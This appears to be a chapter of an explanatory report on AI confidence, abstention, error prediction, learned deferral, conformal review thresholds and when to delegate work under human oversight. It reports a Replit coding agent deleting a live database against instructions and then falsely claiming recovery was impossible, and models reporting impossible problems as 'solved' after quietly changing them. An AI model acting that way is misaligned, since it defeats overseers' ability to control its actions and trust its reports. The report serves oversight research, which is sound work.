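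GPT-4.1 accepted too many contracts throughout and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Declining contracts at random would not have earned it anything, so it must already have had some ability to rank the tasks, but overconfidence had stopped it from using that ability. All the models chose almost rationally given the chances of success they reported. But even after eight contracts, and failing about half the tasks they attempted, every model still expected to succeed more than half the time.

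In the last experiment, ten models worked as agents on 499 programming problems from real software and estimated their chance of success after every action. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only four models were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing than after their first action. Reasoning models did no better than the others. A supervisor therefore can't assume that the confidence an agent reports at the end of a task is more informative than the confidence it reported at the start.

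The newest models in these tests were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Barkan and colleagues turned off reasoning in the first two experiments because a reasoning model could have solved the task before making its prediction.

In a more recent study, *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models an exam of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. In a separate request, each model rated every problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. Akimitsu also made a second version of each problem by adding a passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. The table groups the answers by the model's rating of the original problem.

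| Difficulty rating | Pairs of model and problem | Accuracy on the original | Accuracy with the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 565 | 67% | 49% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 617 | 68% | 53% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 604 | 59% | 49% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 371 | 38% | 32% |

The models could recognise the hardest problems, but among the easier half, their difficulty ratings did not predict their success. The correlation between rating and accuracy was −0.185. A supervisor who read only the answers to the problems rated hardest would have read 17% of the answers and seen about 27% of the errors. A random sample of the same size would have included about 17% of the errors, so the ratings would have helped, but the supervisor would still have missed almost three-quarters of the errors.

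The irrelevant passage made the ratings even less useful. It lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on the problems rated easiest and by 6 points on those rated hardest, partly because the models already got fewer of the hard ones right. With the passage added, the hardest-rated group contained only about 22% of the errors. Models also rated the altered problems slightly easier than the originals on average, though this difference could be due to chance. Real requests often include irrelevant details, so a rating that works on test questions without them may work less well at a help desk.

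These figures pool 38 models, which may use the rating scale differently, so a single model's ratings could be more informative than the table suggests. The models also rated each problem's difficulty rather than their own chance of success, which they might judge better after attempting the problem.

### Questions that have no right answer

Sometimes a model should abstain because the question is flawed. If a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight, any definite dose is a guess. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that the models should not have answered directly. Some of these lacked necessary details, some rested on false premises and some had no known answer.

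No model abstained reliably across all the sets, and larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that training a model to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate on questions that had answers. When information was missing, they often invented it and answered anyway.

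This fits the idea that rewards encourage guessing, since reasoning training typically rewards a model for reaching a correct final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a series of models from successive stages of training, and abstention fell after the stage that used this kind of reward. However, the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025. The AI judge that decided whether a response counted as an abstention agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

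The reasoning models expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. A supervisor could try to use those doubts, but counting them as abstentions also produced more false alarms, especially from a model whose training encouraged it to keep questioning itself. Instructions that described when to abstain worked better, increasing abstention without causing many more refusals of answerable questions.

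Newer models are much better at spotting faulty questions, but they don't always report what they have spotted in a usable way. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, with one valid and one physically impossible version in each pair. In one impossible version, a gauge showed the end of a beam moving down by 2.84 mm when the rest of the data implied it would lift by 3.49 mm. Models had to end each reply with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve", and they weren't told that a problem might be flawed.

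Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of 90. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but in 11 the model changed the problem to one that made sense, solved that, and reported the original as solved.

An engineer who read the whole reply would have seen the warning, but software that read only the status would have passed the answer on as sound. Five of the 11 replies mentioned the change only in the main text, not in the field for the model's reasons. Whether a model's doubts help a supervisor can therefore depend on which part of the output the software reads.

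Yang and Wang later changed the form that four Claude models had to fill in. They replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and an explanation.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

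With the new form, the models rejected almost all of the impossible problems, but three of them solved fewer valid ones. For Sonnet 5.5, which had already rejected most of the impossible problems, the change did slightly more harm than good. Supervisors who ask a model to report more doubts should also test whether it still completes valid tasks.

They should also repeat the test. With the original form and the same instructions, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three early runs, but only 12 in a run about a day later. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or the model's behaviour varied that much anyway.

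### Confident errors and needless abstentions

The model was confident in any error that gets past a confidence threshold. In the customer-service example, a 95% cut-off reduces the wrong replies sent from 100 to 15. A reviewer who samples the replies at random must then read about 47 to find one error, compared with 10 before. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and a reviewer who knows the model was confident may read less carefully.

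The remaining errors may also be on questions that people would not think to check. Moros-Daval points out that researchers working on abstention have usually tried to improve overall accuracy, without examining whether models decline questions that users find easy or hard. If a model mostly declines questions that look hard, a larger share of its remaining errors will be on questions that look easy. A supervisor can check for this by measuring the error rate among the answers given at each level of difficulty.

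Confidence scores are least useful when errors are very expensive. If a wrong reply cost $5,000 instead of $50, Chow's rule would set the threshold at 99.9%. The model in the example is never that confident, so every question should go to a clerk. If another model did give scores of 99.9%, the firm would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen replies with those scores, and find no errors, before it could rely on them. Those are the same replies the firm would hope to leave unchecked by using the scores.

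A model can also abstain too often. One that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors but is useless. Raising the cut-off in the example from 95% to 99% saves $500 by preventing 10 more errors, but it sends another 200 questions to the clerk, which costs $1,000. The model had been right about 190 of those questions.

A model can abstain often without being cautious about the right things. In Yang and Wang's study, the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 14 of the valid problems and only 10 of the impossible ones, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand. A supervisor who looked only at its rejections of impossible problems might have thought it was better at spotting flaws than Opus 4.8, which rejected 7 in its first run.

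The right amount of abstention also varies by user. If an error cost $20 instead of $50, the threshold in the example would be 75%, and the model should send the replies in which it is 80% confident. If a developer sets one threshold for everyone, the model will abstain too often for some users and too rarely for others.

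## Trained error predictors and rules for passing cases to people

A separate program, called an error predictor, may predict a model's errors better than the model's own stated confidence does. Developers can train it on a record of the model's past successes and failures to estimate how likely the model is to get a new task right. The predictor doesn't need the model's answer, so it can also help decide whether to give the task to a person instead.

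### Predicting errors from what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, predict errors from how demanding a question is. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were away might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

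The researchers used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and ran 15 models, including GPT-4o, on the same questions. For each model, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to estimate the chance of success from the 19 numbers. They compared these forests with two predictors that used the question's text. The table shows each predictor's average AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5.

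| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the question's demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The full text, read by a specially trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| An average of numerical codes for the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings held up best on unfamiliar questions, perhaps because "needs a lot of logical reasoning" means the same thing in law as in chemistry, whereas patterns in wording don't transfer between subjects. The word-code predictor scored only 0.40 for GPT-4o on new benchmarks, so using it to choose what to check would have been worse than choosing at random.

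Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 30 errors and a reviewer reads the 200 with the highest risk scores. If the risk scores of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, the reviewer will see about 21 of the errors at an AUROC of 0.84 and about 16 at 0.75, compared with about 6 in a random sample of 200. The better predictor is about as useful as the clerk who could pick out 200 replies containing 20 of the errors.

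Part of this success comes from distinguishing hard kinds of task from easy ones, since the 63 tasks varied widely in difficulty and format. On a more uniform set of exam questions, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that most of their 492 model-predictor pairs performed close to chance, and the best reached an AUROC of only about 0.7. Their predictors also used only the question's text, so the results are not directly comparable.

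Reasoning models were harder to predict on unfamiliar material. AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, when the predictors moved from familiar tasks to new benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the predictors' training data, including a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. That shortage will get worse as models improve, unless someone keeps writing harder questions. A later version, published in *Nature* under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), adds comparisons with other ways of classifying tasks, such as a single rating of general difficulty.

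### Predicting errors from how a model reads the question

Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, look for signs that a model has misread its input. From the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens in a sentence, the researchers calculated how surprising it found each one, as

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the token)

along with measures of how uncertain the model was about what would come next. They then trained predictors on these numbers, using sentences with idioms, metaphors and similar figures of speech. A model might take "Washington" to mean the city when the writer means the US government, for instance.

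They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers that the predictor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This score can look high just because a model is often wrong. If a share *e* of answers is wrong, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 2*e*/(1 + *e*). The table compares this with a small neural network's published scores on the idiom questions, out of 100. The "flag everything" column is calculated from each model's accuracy.

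| Model | Wrong answers | Flag everything | Predictor using the whole sentence | Predictor also using the idiom's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74% | 85 | 85 | 82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 61 | 78 | 76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 46 | 41 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16% | 28 | 6 | 28 |

The predictor clearly beat flagging every answer only for Llama-3.2-3B. F1 depends on where the researchers set the cut-off, so the signals may rank answers better than these scores suggest. But the results give little reason to expect the method to work on a strong model. Mi and colleagues also tested each predictor on new questions from the same dataset they had trained it on, so their tests don't measure how well it would do on unfamiliar tasks.

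A predictor can also use what a model writes when asked whether it can answer a question. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models this on six benchmarks. The replies revealed a rough shared sense of which questions were hard, but almost nothing about each model's particular strengths. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple program trained on surface features of the written reasoning predicted success better than the model's final yes or no.

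### When to pass a case to a person

An error forecast alone does not settle who should do a task, because the person might get it wrong too. Learned deferral trains a rule that sends each case either to the model or to a person, according to which is expected to do less harm. Let *p*ₘ be the model's chance of getting the case right, *p*ₕ the person's chance, *w* the cost of a wrong answer and *c* the cost of asking the person. The rule is to pass the case on if

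(1 − *p*ₕ)*w* + *c* < (1 − *p*ₘ)*w*

which is the same as

*p*ₕ − *p*ₘ > *c*/*w*

In the earlier customer-service example, a wrong reply cost $50 and a clerk's time cost $5, so passing a question to the clerk saves money only if the clerk's chance of being right is more than 10 percentage points higher than the model's. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of answering a refund question correctly and the clerk has a 95% chance. Passing the question to the clerk costs an average of $7.50 ($2.50 for the clerk's errors and $5 for the time), while sending the model's answer costs an average of $10, so the clerk should answer.

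On a question about an obscure tariff, the model might have a 55% chance of being right and the clerk 60%. Passing the question on costs $25 and using the model's answer costs $22.50, so the model should answer, even though it is much less likely to be right than before. Chow's rule would send both questions to the clerk, because it uses only the model's chance of success and a fixed cost of abstaining.

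Madras and colleagues introduced learned deferral in 2018. They showed that a system could be more accurate and fairer if it took account of a particular expert's strengths and biases. Such a system was hard to train because standard methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, and a count of mistakes changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag solved this in 2020 by treating "pass to the person" as one more answer the model could give. Training rewards the model for putting probability on the right answer and, whenever the person got that case right, on passing it to them. With enough data, this leads to the rule above with *c* set to zero.

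Two studies from late 2026 extend the rule to experts who tire and experts who are busy, though neither had people answer the cases passed to them. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) starts from evidence that experts' accuracy changes during the day. In one study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and passes on fewer cases when the expert seems to be tiring. It consistently beat a standard deferral system at classifying images, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech, but the experts were simulated, some of them from the records of real people.

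### What the rule has to know about people

A deferral system learns *p*ₕ from cases where it has both a person's decision and the right answer. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes collecting such cases as often impractical and prohibitively expensive, and notes that much earlier work assumed the same expert would be present in training and in use. Estimating an 80% success rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 250 decisions. A firm would need about 25,000 to estimate a separate rate for each of ten clerks on each of ten kinds of question.

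Using a person's overall accuracy instead can make the system worse than the model alone. Suppose a clerk gets 95% of ordinary questions right, but only 75% of those the model has an 80% chance of getting right. A rule based on the 95% figure would pass 200 such questions to the clerk, who would get 50 wrong, compared with 40 for the model. At the costs above, passing them to the clerk raises the total from $2,000 to $3,500.

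Even accurate records may mislead once deferral starts, because they come from people who saw the usual mix of work. Under deferral, people see only the cases left after the model has taken those it handles better. A day of only difficult cases may be more tiring, and people may put in less effort when they know a system has chosen their cases. Huang and colleagues point out that deferral methods typically treat human accuracy and effort as fixed. A firm can check whether people's accuracy has changed by measuring it again on the cases they receive under deferral.

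### Limited time and missing feedback

If the clerk has time for only some of the questions, it is best to pass on those where the clerk's advantage over the model is largest. Suppose there are 100 refund questions and 100 tariff questions like those above, and the clerk can answer 100. Passing on the questions the model is least likely to get right would send the clerk the tariff questions and prevent 5 errors on average. Passing on the refund questions instead would prevent 15.

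Passing a question to a person also delays the others in the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in the cost of asking. If one more question would add $6 of waiting costs in the example, *c* rises from $5 to $11 and the clerk's advantage must exceed 22 percentage points. The refund questions would then stay with the model. In tests with Qwen language models on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made a difference only when experts fell behind.

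Saketos and colleagues also deal with missing evidence, because their system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews the question. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time at some level of confidence, but gets the first five reviewed questions right, which has a 17% chance. A system that concludes the model is always right at that level will stop sending such questions for review, so it will never get the evidence to correct its estimate. The researchers instead use a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy. After five right answers in a row, for example, the lower 95% confidence limit is only 55%, so the system would keep sending these questions to experts until it had better evidence.

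Their experts are always right, which makes the problem easier. With fallible experts, the system would sometimes learn from wrong corrections, and it would have to estimate the experts' accuracy as well as the model's.

### When people and models make the same errors

Deferral cannot help with a case that both the person and the model would get wrong. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure how often this happens before they adopt a language model. A clinician records a diagnosis without seeing the model's answer, the model works from the same information, and evaluators compare both answers with an agreed correct diagnosis. The paper's example uses invented figures for 1,000 cases.

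| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 84.5% | 8.0% |
| Model wrong | 6.0% | 1.5% |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases, the model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), so the actual overlap is 2.1 times as high. A perfect deferral rule, which always chose whichever of the two was right, would still leave 1.5% of cases wrong. If the clinician also made every one of the model's errors, the best possible rule would leave 7.5% wrong, no better than using the model for everything.

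Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a tool if the overlap in errors is more than 1.2 times what chance would produce. That seems too strict as a general standard. In their example, the clinician would still be right on 80% of the cases the model gets wrong, compared with 90.5% if their errors were unrelated, so passing cases between them could still prevent a lot of harm. The test also needs a very large audit, because at these error rates a clinician and model with completely unrelated errors would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. The share of cases that both get wrong, weighted by severity, measures the remaining harm more directly.

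People and AI are likely to fail on some of the same cases. Amoei and colleagues cite a study in which tumours that were hard for radiologists to find on breast scans were also hard for AI. But another study they cite, of 2,133 written medical cases, found that models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled physicians' errors. This suggests that a person can often correct a model where a second model would repeat the mistake. Amoei and colleagues did not measure this overlap, and they know of no hospital that has published an audit of it in its own cases.

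An audit in which a person and a model answer separately can also overstate how well they will work together. In an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, a model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% when it answered first. In another trial, doctors who saw incorrect advice from a language model were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training on AI. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the model's, and a second clinician to settle disagreements. In their example, at least 14% of cases would need the second clinician.

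### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods compare each new case with past ones to turn a risk score into a rule with guaranteed average performance. For example, they can set a threshold so that a new error has at least a 90% chance of scoring above it.

Suppose a firm has found 99 past errors through random checks and an error predictor has given each a risk score. The firm sets its threshold at the tenth-lowest score and reviews every new output that scores at or above it. If a new error comes from the same process as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with theirs. It has a 10% chance of being among the lowest ten, so on average at least 90% of new errors will reach a reviewer. In general, with *n* past errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the firm uses the *k*th-lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down.

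The guarantee holds however bad the predictor is, but a worse predictor makes reviewers read more. With a 3% error rate and the same bell curves as before, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.84 would flag about 46% of all outputs, one with an AUROC of 0.75 would flag about 64%, and one with useless scores would flag 90%. The guarantee therefore doesn't help a supervisor who hoped to read only a tenth of the outputs.

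Three further limits matter for oversight:

- The 90% is an average over all errors. If a tenth of the errors concern drug doses, the rule could miss every one of those and still meet its target.
- It is also an average over the samples the firm might have drawn. With 99 past errors, the true miss rate for one particular threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 17%.
- It covers only whether an error reaches a reviewer. If reviewers notice 40% of the errors they see, they will catch about 36% of all errors.

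A firm needs at least 99 past errors to guarantee that 99% of errors reach a reviewer, and with only 99 it would have to set the threshold at the lowest score among them. To find 99 errors, it has to check about 3,300 random outputs if the error rate is 3%, and about 33,000 if it is 0.3%.

### New models and new tasks

Conformal guarantees, error predictors and deferral rules all depend on future cases resembling past ones. A new model may fix the errors that a predictor learned to recognise and make different ones. A more accurate model can also make more errors that no deferral rule can correct. Suppose an update cuts the model's error rate in the clinical example from 7.5% to 5%, but half of the remaining errors are on cases that the clinician also gets wrong. The share of cases that both get wrong then rises from 1.5% to 2.5%.

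Some methods reduce the work of starting again. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' ratings describe the questions, so they remain valid when the model changes. A developer only has to run the new model on the questions and train a new predictor, which takes seconds. Pacchiardi and colleagues also point to earlier work on a single predictor that shares information across many models, so that each new model needs fewer test questions. But neither method measures the people's errors. Amoei and colleagues call for a new audit after every significant update, which they admit will be hardest where vendors update often.

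*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied greatly between different prediction tasks based on the same dataset. A model's success at predicting people's income from a survey, for instance, would be weak evidence that it can predict their health from the same survey. The paper recommends testing the model on each task separately.

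A supervisor can watch for such changes by continuing to check some outputs at random, including those the predictor does not flag, but may notice them late. Suppose the predictor flags 460 of 1,000 outputs and misses 3 of the 30 errors. If a change in the tasks triples the number of missed errors to 9, a reviewer who checks 50 of the 540 unflagged outputs at random will find no errors about 40% of the time.

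## Deciding what to delegate when errors cannot be foreseen

Confidence scores, error predictors and human judgement are all ways of trying to identify the cases a system will get wrong. Even if none of them is reliable, the system's average error rate and the harm its errors do may be enough to decide whether to delegate.

### The expected-loss rule

Suppose delegating a task saves *S*, and the system gets the task wrong with probability *e*. With probability *u*, someone notices the error and undoes it at a cost of *R*. Otherwise the error costs *H*. If the errors a person would make on the same task cost *B* on average, delegating is worthwhile when

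*S* + *B* > *e*[*uR* + (1 − *u*)*H*]

The table applies this to two systems that each get 1% of tasks wrong and save $4 per task. For simplicity, the people they replace make no errors.

| | Filing documents | Paying invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone undoes an error | 95% | 20% |
| Cost of undoing it | $10 | $50 |
| Cost if nobody does | $200 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss per task | $0.20 | $40.10 |

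The firm should let the first system work alone but not the second, even though they have the same error rate and their errors may be equally hard to foresee.

The firm could also limit the losses from the second system's errors. If the system could pay only invoices of up to $250, an error that nobody undid would cost at most $250, and the expected loss would fall to $2.10. If the firm instead held every payment for a day and staff used that time to cancel 95% of the wrong ones, the expected loss would be $2.98. Either change would make delegation worthwhile, even if the firm could not predict which payments would be wrong.

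### What a measured error rate can justify

A low error rate on the same kind of work is the most direct reason to delegate, but a system prone to rare disasters can easily have a good record. If one task in 10,000 causes a loss of $1 million, the expected loss on every task rises by $100. Yet the system would have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a disaster. For losses this large, it is safer to restrict what the system can do than to rely on its record.

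An AI's record on one kind of work is also weak evidence of how it will do on others. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time. Evidence from one class does not count towards another, and some actions always need approval. Under this rule, an agent that has edited test files for months without trouble would still have to earn permission to change a database. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, takes a similar approach. According to IT Brief UK, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication before the AI handles that class alone.

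### Limits and reversibility

Losses can add up even when each action is limited. If the invoice system made the same $250 mistake 1,000 times, the firm would lose $250,000, so it also needs a daily limit on total payments.

Being able to undo an error helps only if someone notices it. If staff noticed just 40% of misfiled documents, the expected loss from the filing system would rise from $0.20 to $1.24 per document. That is still less than the $4 saved, but the net saving would fall from $3.80 to $2.76.

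Before delegating work, a firm should also make sure it can undo errors. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Replit coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A firm with tested backups that the agent cannot access does not have to rely on the agent to know whether its data can be recovered.

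Buyers may have trouble finding out whether an agent's actions can be undone. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) counted how many of 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers, clearly described each kind of control.

| What the document clearly describes | Documents, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent gets access to tools | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
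| Where the agent stops for a check | 6 |
| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How someone affected can challenge an action | 1 |

Developers may have controls that they don't publish, so the controls may be more common than these counts suggest. But a buyer who relies on public documents will still learn much more about what agents can do than about how to repair the damage they cause. Shi and DiFranzo also argue that checks belong before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, such as sending a payment.

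### Liability and insurance

Liability determines who pays for an error. It can give the organisation that decides how much to check a reason to check more, though it cannot undo an injury. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

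Insurance spreads the cost of errors, but it does not make delegation worthwhile when expected losses exceed the savings. An insurer covering the original invoice system would have to charge more than $40 per payment to break even, ten times what the system saves. Insurance is useful when delegation is worthwhile on average but a single loss could bankrupt the firm. The insurer still needs to estimate how often errors happen and how bad they are, so insurance cannot replace a measured error rate.

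### Errors over long tasks

An agent often has to complete many steps, and a small chance of error at each one adds up. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, given that all earlier steps succeeded, the chance that they all succeed is *p*ⁿ. With 100 steps and a 99% success rate at each, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

This figure assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way and that every task is equally risky. The table shows what happens when those assumptions change.

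| 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error at first | Runs with no uncorrected error | Uncorrected errors per run (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent and nobody corrects them | 37% | 1.0 |
| The agent corrects 80% of its errors immediately | 82% | 0.2 |
| A tenth of tasks have a 9.1% error rate per step, the rest 0.1% | 81% | 1.0 |
| After the first error, the rate rises to 5% per step | 37% | 2.5 |

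Recovery from errors makes the biggest difference. An agent that corrects most of its own errors can complete long tasks reliably even if it gets one step in a hundred wrong. But this depends on the corrections being right, and Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models asked to reconsider their answers sometimes changed correct ones to wrong ones.

The last two rows show different kinds of correlation. If errors are concentrated in a few difficult tasks, 81% of runs finish without an error instead of 37%, but failed runs average about five errors each, compared with fewer than two when errors are independent. If one error leads to others, the share of clean runs stays at 37%, because the chance of a first error is the same, but the failed runs need more repair. A supervisor who knew only the average error rate per step could not tell whether 37% or 81% of runs would be clean.

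Li and colleagues use the same formula to decide how far apart to place checks. If the work between two checks should be free of errors with probability τ, the largest number of steps between them is

ln τ / ln *p*

rounded down. With a 99% success rate per step and a target of 90%, the supervisor should check every 10 steps. With a target of 80%, every 22 steps is enough.

In their own example, each step has a 95% chance of success, a check comes every 13 steps, and each check repairs 99% of faulty work. Over 100 steps, the chance that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. With a single check at the end, it is at most 1%. The single check does better because it has only one chance to fail, and because they assume it repairs 100 steps of work as reliably as 13. Neither figure includes harm done before the check, so the best reason to check midway is to stop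 an action that nobody can undo later.

### Taking back control after an error

If one error makes others more likely, a supervisor who sees an error has a reason to take over, even if they can't predict where the next one will be. Yan and colleagues looked for this pattern in two sets of records. In one coding session, an agent tried to open a file in the wrong place and later reported that some setup instructions were missing, although it had already seen them.

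In both sets, a model that used an agent's earlier errors predicted later ones slightly better than a similar model that did not. In the larger set, which had 270 failures in 9,017 decisions, the improvement equaled about 3% of the uncertainty someone would have if they knew only the average failure rate. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the labels in the coding records are provisional.

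A simplified version of their model shows how a supervisor could use this. Suppose an agent normally has a 1% chance of error at each step. An error adds 4 percentage points to that chance, and the addition halves every 10 steps. If the last error was *k* steps ago, the chance of error at the next step is

1% + 4% × 2^(−*k*/10)

If an error costs $50, and $1 of supervision prevents any error in a step, supervision is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 2%. The supervisor should therefore take over for 20 steps after an error, and for 30 steps after two errors in quick succession.

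Yan and colleagues trained a program to decide whether the AI or the human should be in charge of a simulated project, and how thoroughly to check the work. The program did better than leaving either one permanently in charge, but the best amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started in charge, the human was in control 46% of the time under the basic settings. This fell to 1% when errors were half as likely to cause further errors, and rose to 74% when they were one and a half times as likely. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real project, so the simulation is better evidence for having a human take over after errors than for any particular rule for doing so.

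The program also received prompt notice of every error, whereas real reviewers often miss errors. Its handovers took time, but Yan and colleagues note that a critical incident may require an immediate override. A rule that responds only after an error cannot prevent irreversible harm from the first one.

### Whether the overseer can still take over

Yan and colleagues assume that the human is costly but reliable. Mitchell and colleagues dispute this, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who watch an agent do the work get less practice at doing it themselves, and their attention fades when they rarely need to step in. This leaves them less prepared for the rare cases where they are most needed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983.

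Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make agents harder to oversee. Developers often train AI on people's approvals, so if tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, simplified summaries that discourage closer inspection.

One proposal is that overseers regularly do the work without AI, rotate between tasks, and have no personal stake in approving the output. Another is to watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Some of the evidence comes from self-reports and early studies, so it is unclear how quickly overseers lose their skills. People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but one counterargument is that users have to authorise an agent's actions, whereas they only evaluate a search engine's results.

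Delegating with a human fallback has an ongoing cost. If staff file one document in ten by hand to stay in practice, the filing system saves an average of $3.60 per document instead of $4. A firm that skips this practice saves more at first, but may have nobody who can take over when the system fails.

The law also depends on capable overseers. According to Li and colleagues, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems with oversight measures proportionate to the systems' risks, autonomy and context. Mitchell and colleagues list what overseers should be able to do: watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its outputs, override or reverse them, and intervene in its operation.

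None of these duties requires an overseer to predict individual errors. But Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically carry them out at every decision. An overseer can reverse an output only if the action is reversible and someone notices the error in time. A firm that delegates only reversible work and keeps its staff in practice is much more likely to provide the oversight that Article 14 describes.

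### Staged autonomy in Utah

Staged autonomy means giving a system more freedom as its record grows. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot excludes severe acne and limits the system to preapproved treatments applied to the skin. According to Nolla, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases.

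| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every case afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample afterwards |

Accounts of the later reviews differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, quotes the company as promising reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written state approval.

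If physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three would put the true error rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Finding no errors in 500 cases would put it below 0.6%. These limits assume that physicians recognise every error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

The pilot does not require perfect agreement, though. A system could pass with 5 disagreements in 100 cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 10%. With 25 disagreements in 500, the true rate could be up to about 7%. The Utah Department of Commerce describes stricter conditions for another pilot: more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Meeting them would put the true disagreement rate below about 3.6% after the first stage and 1.6% after the second.

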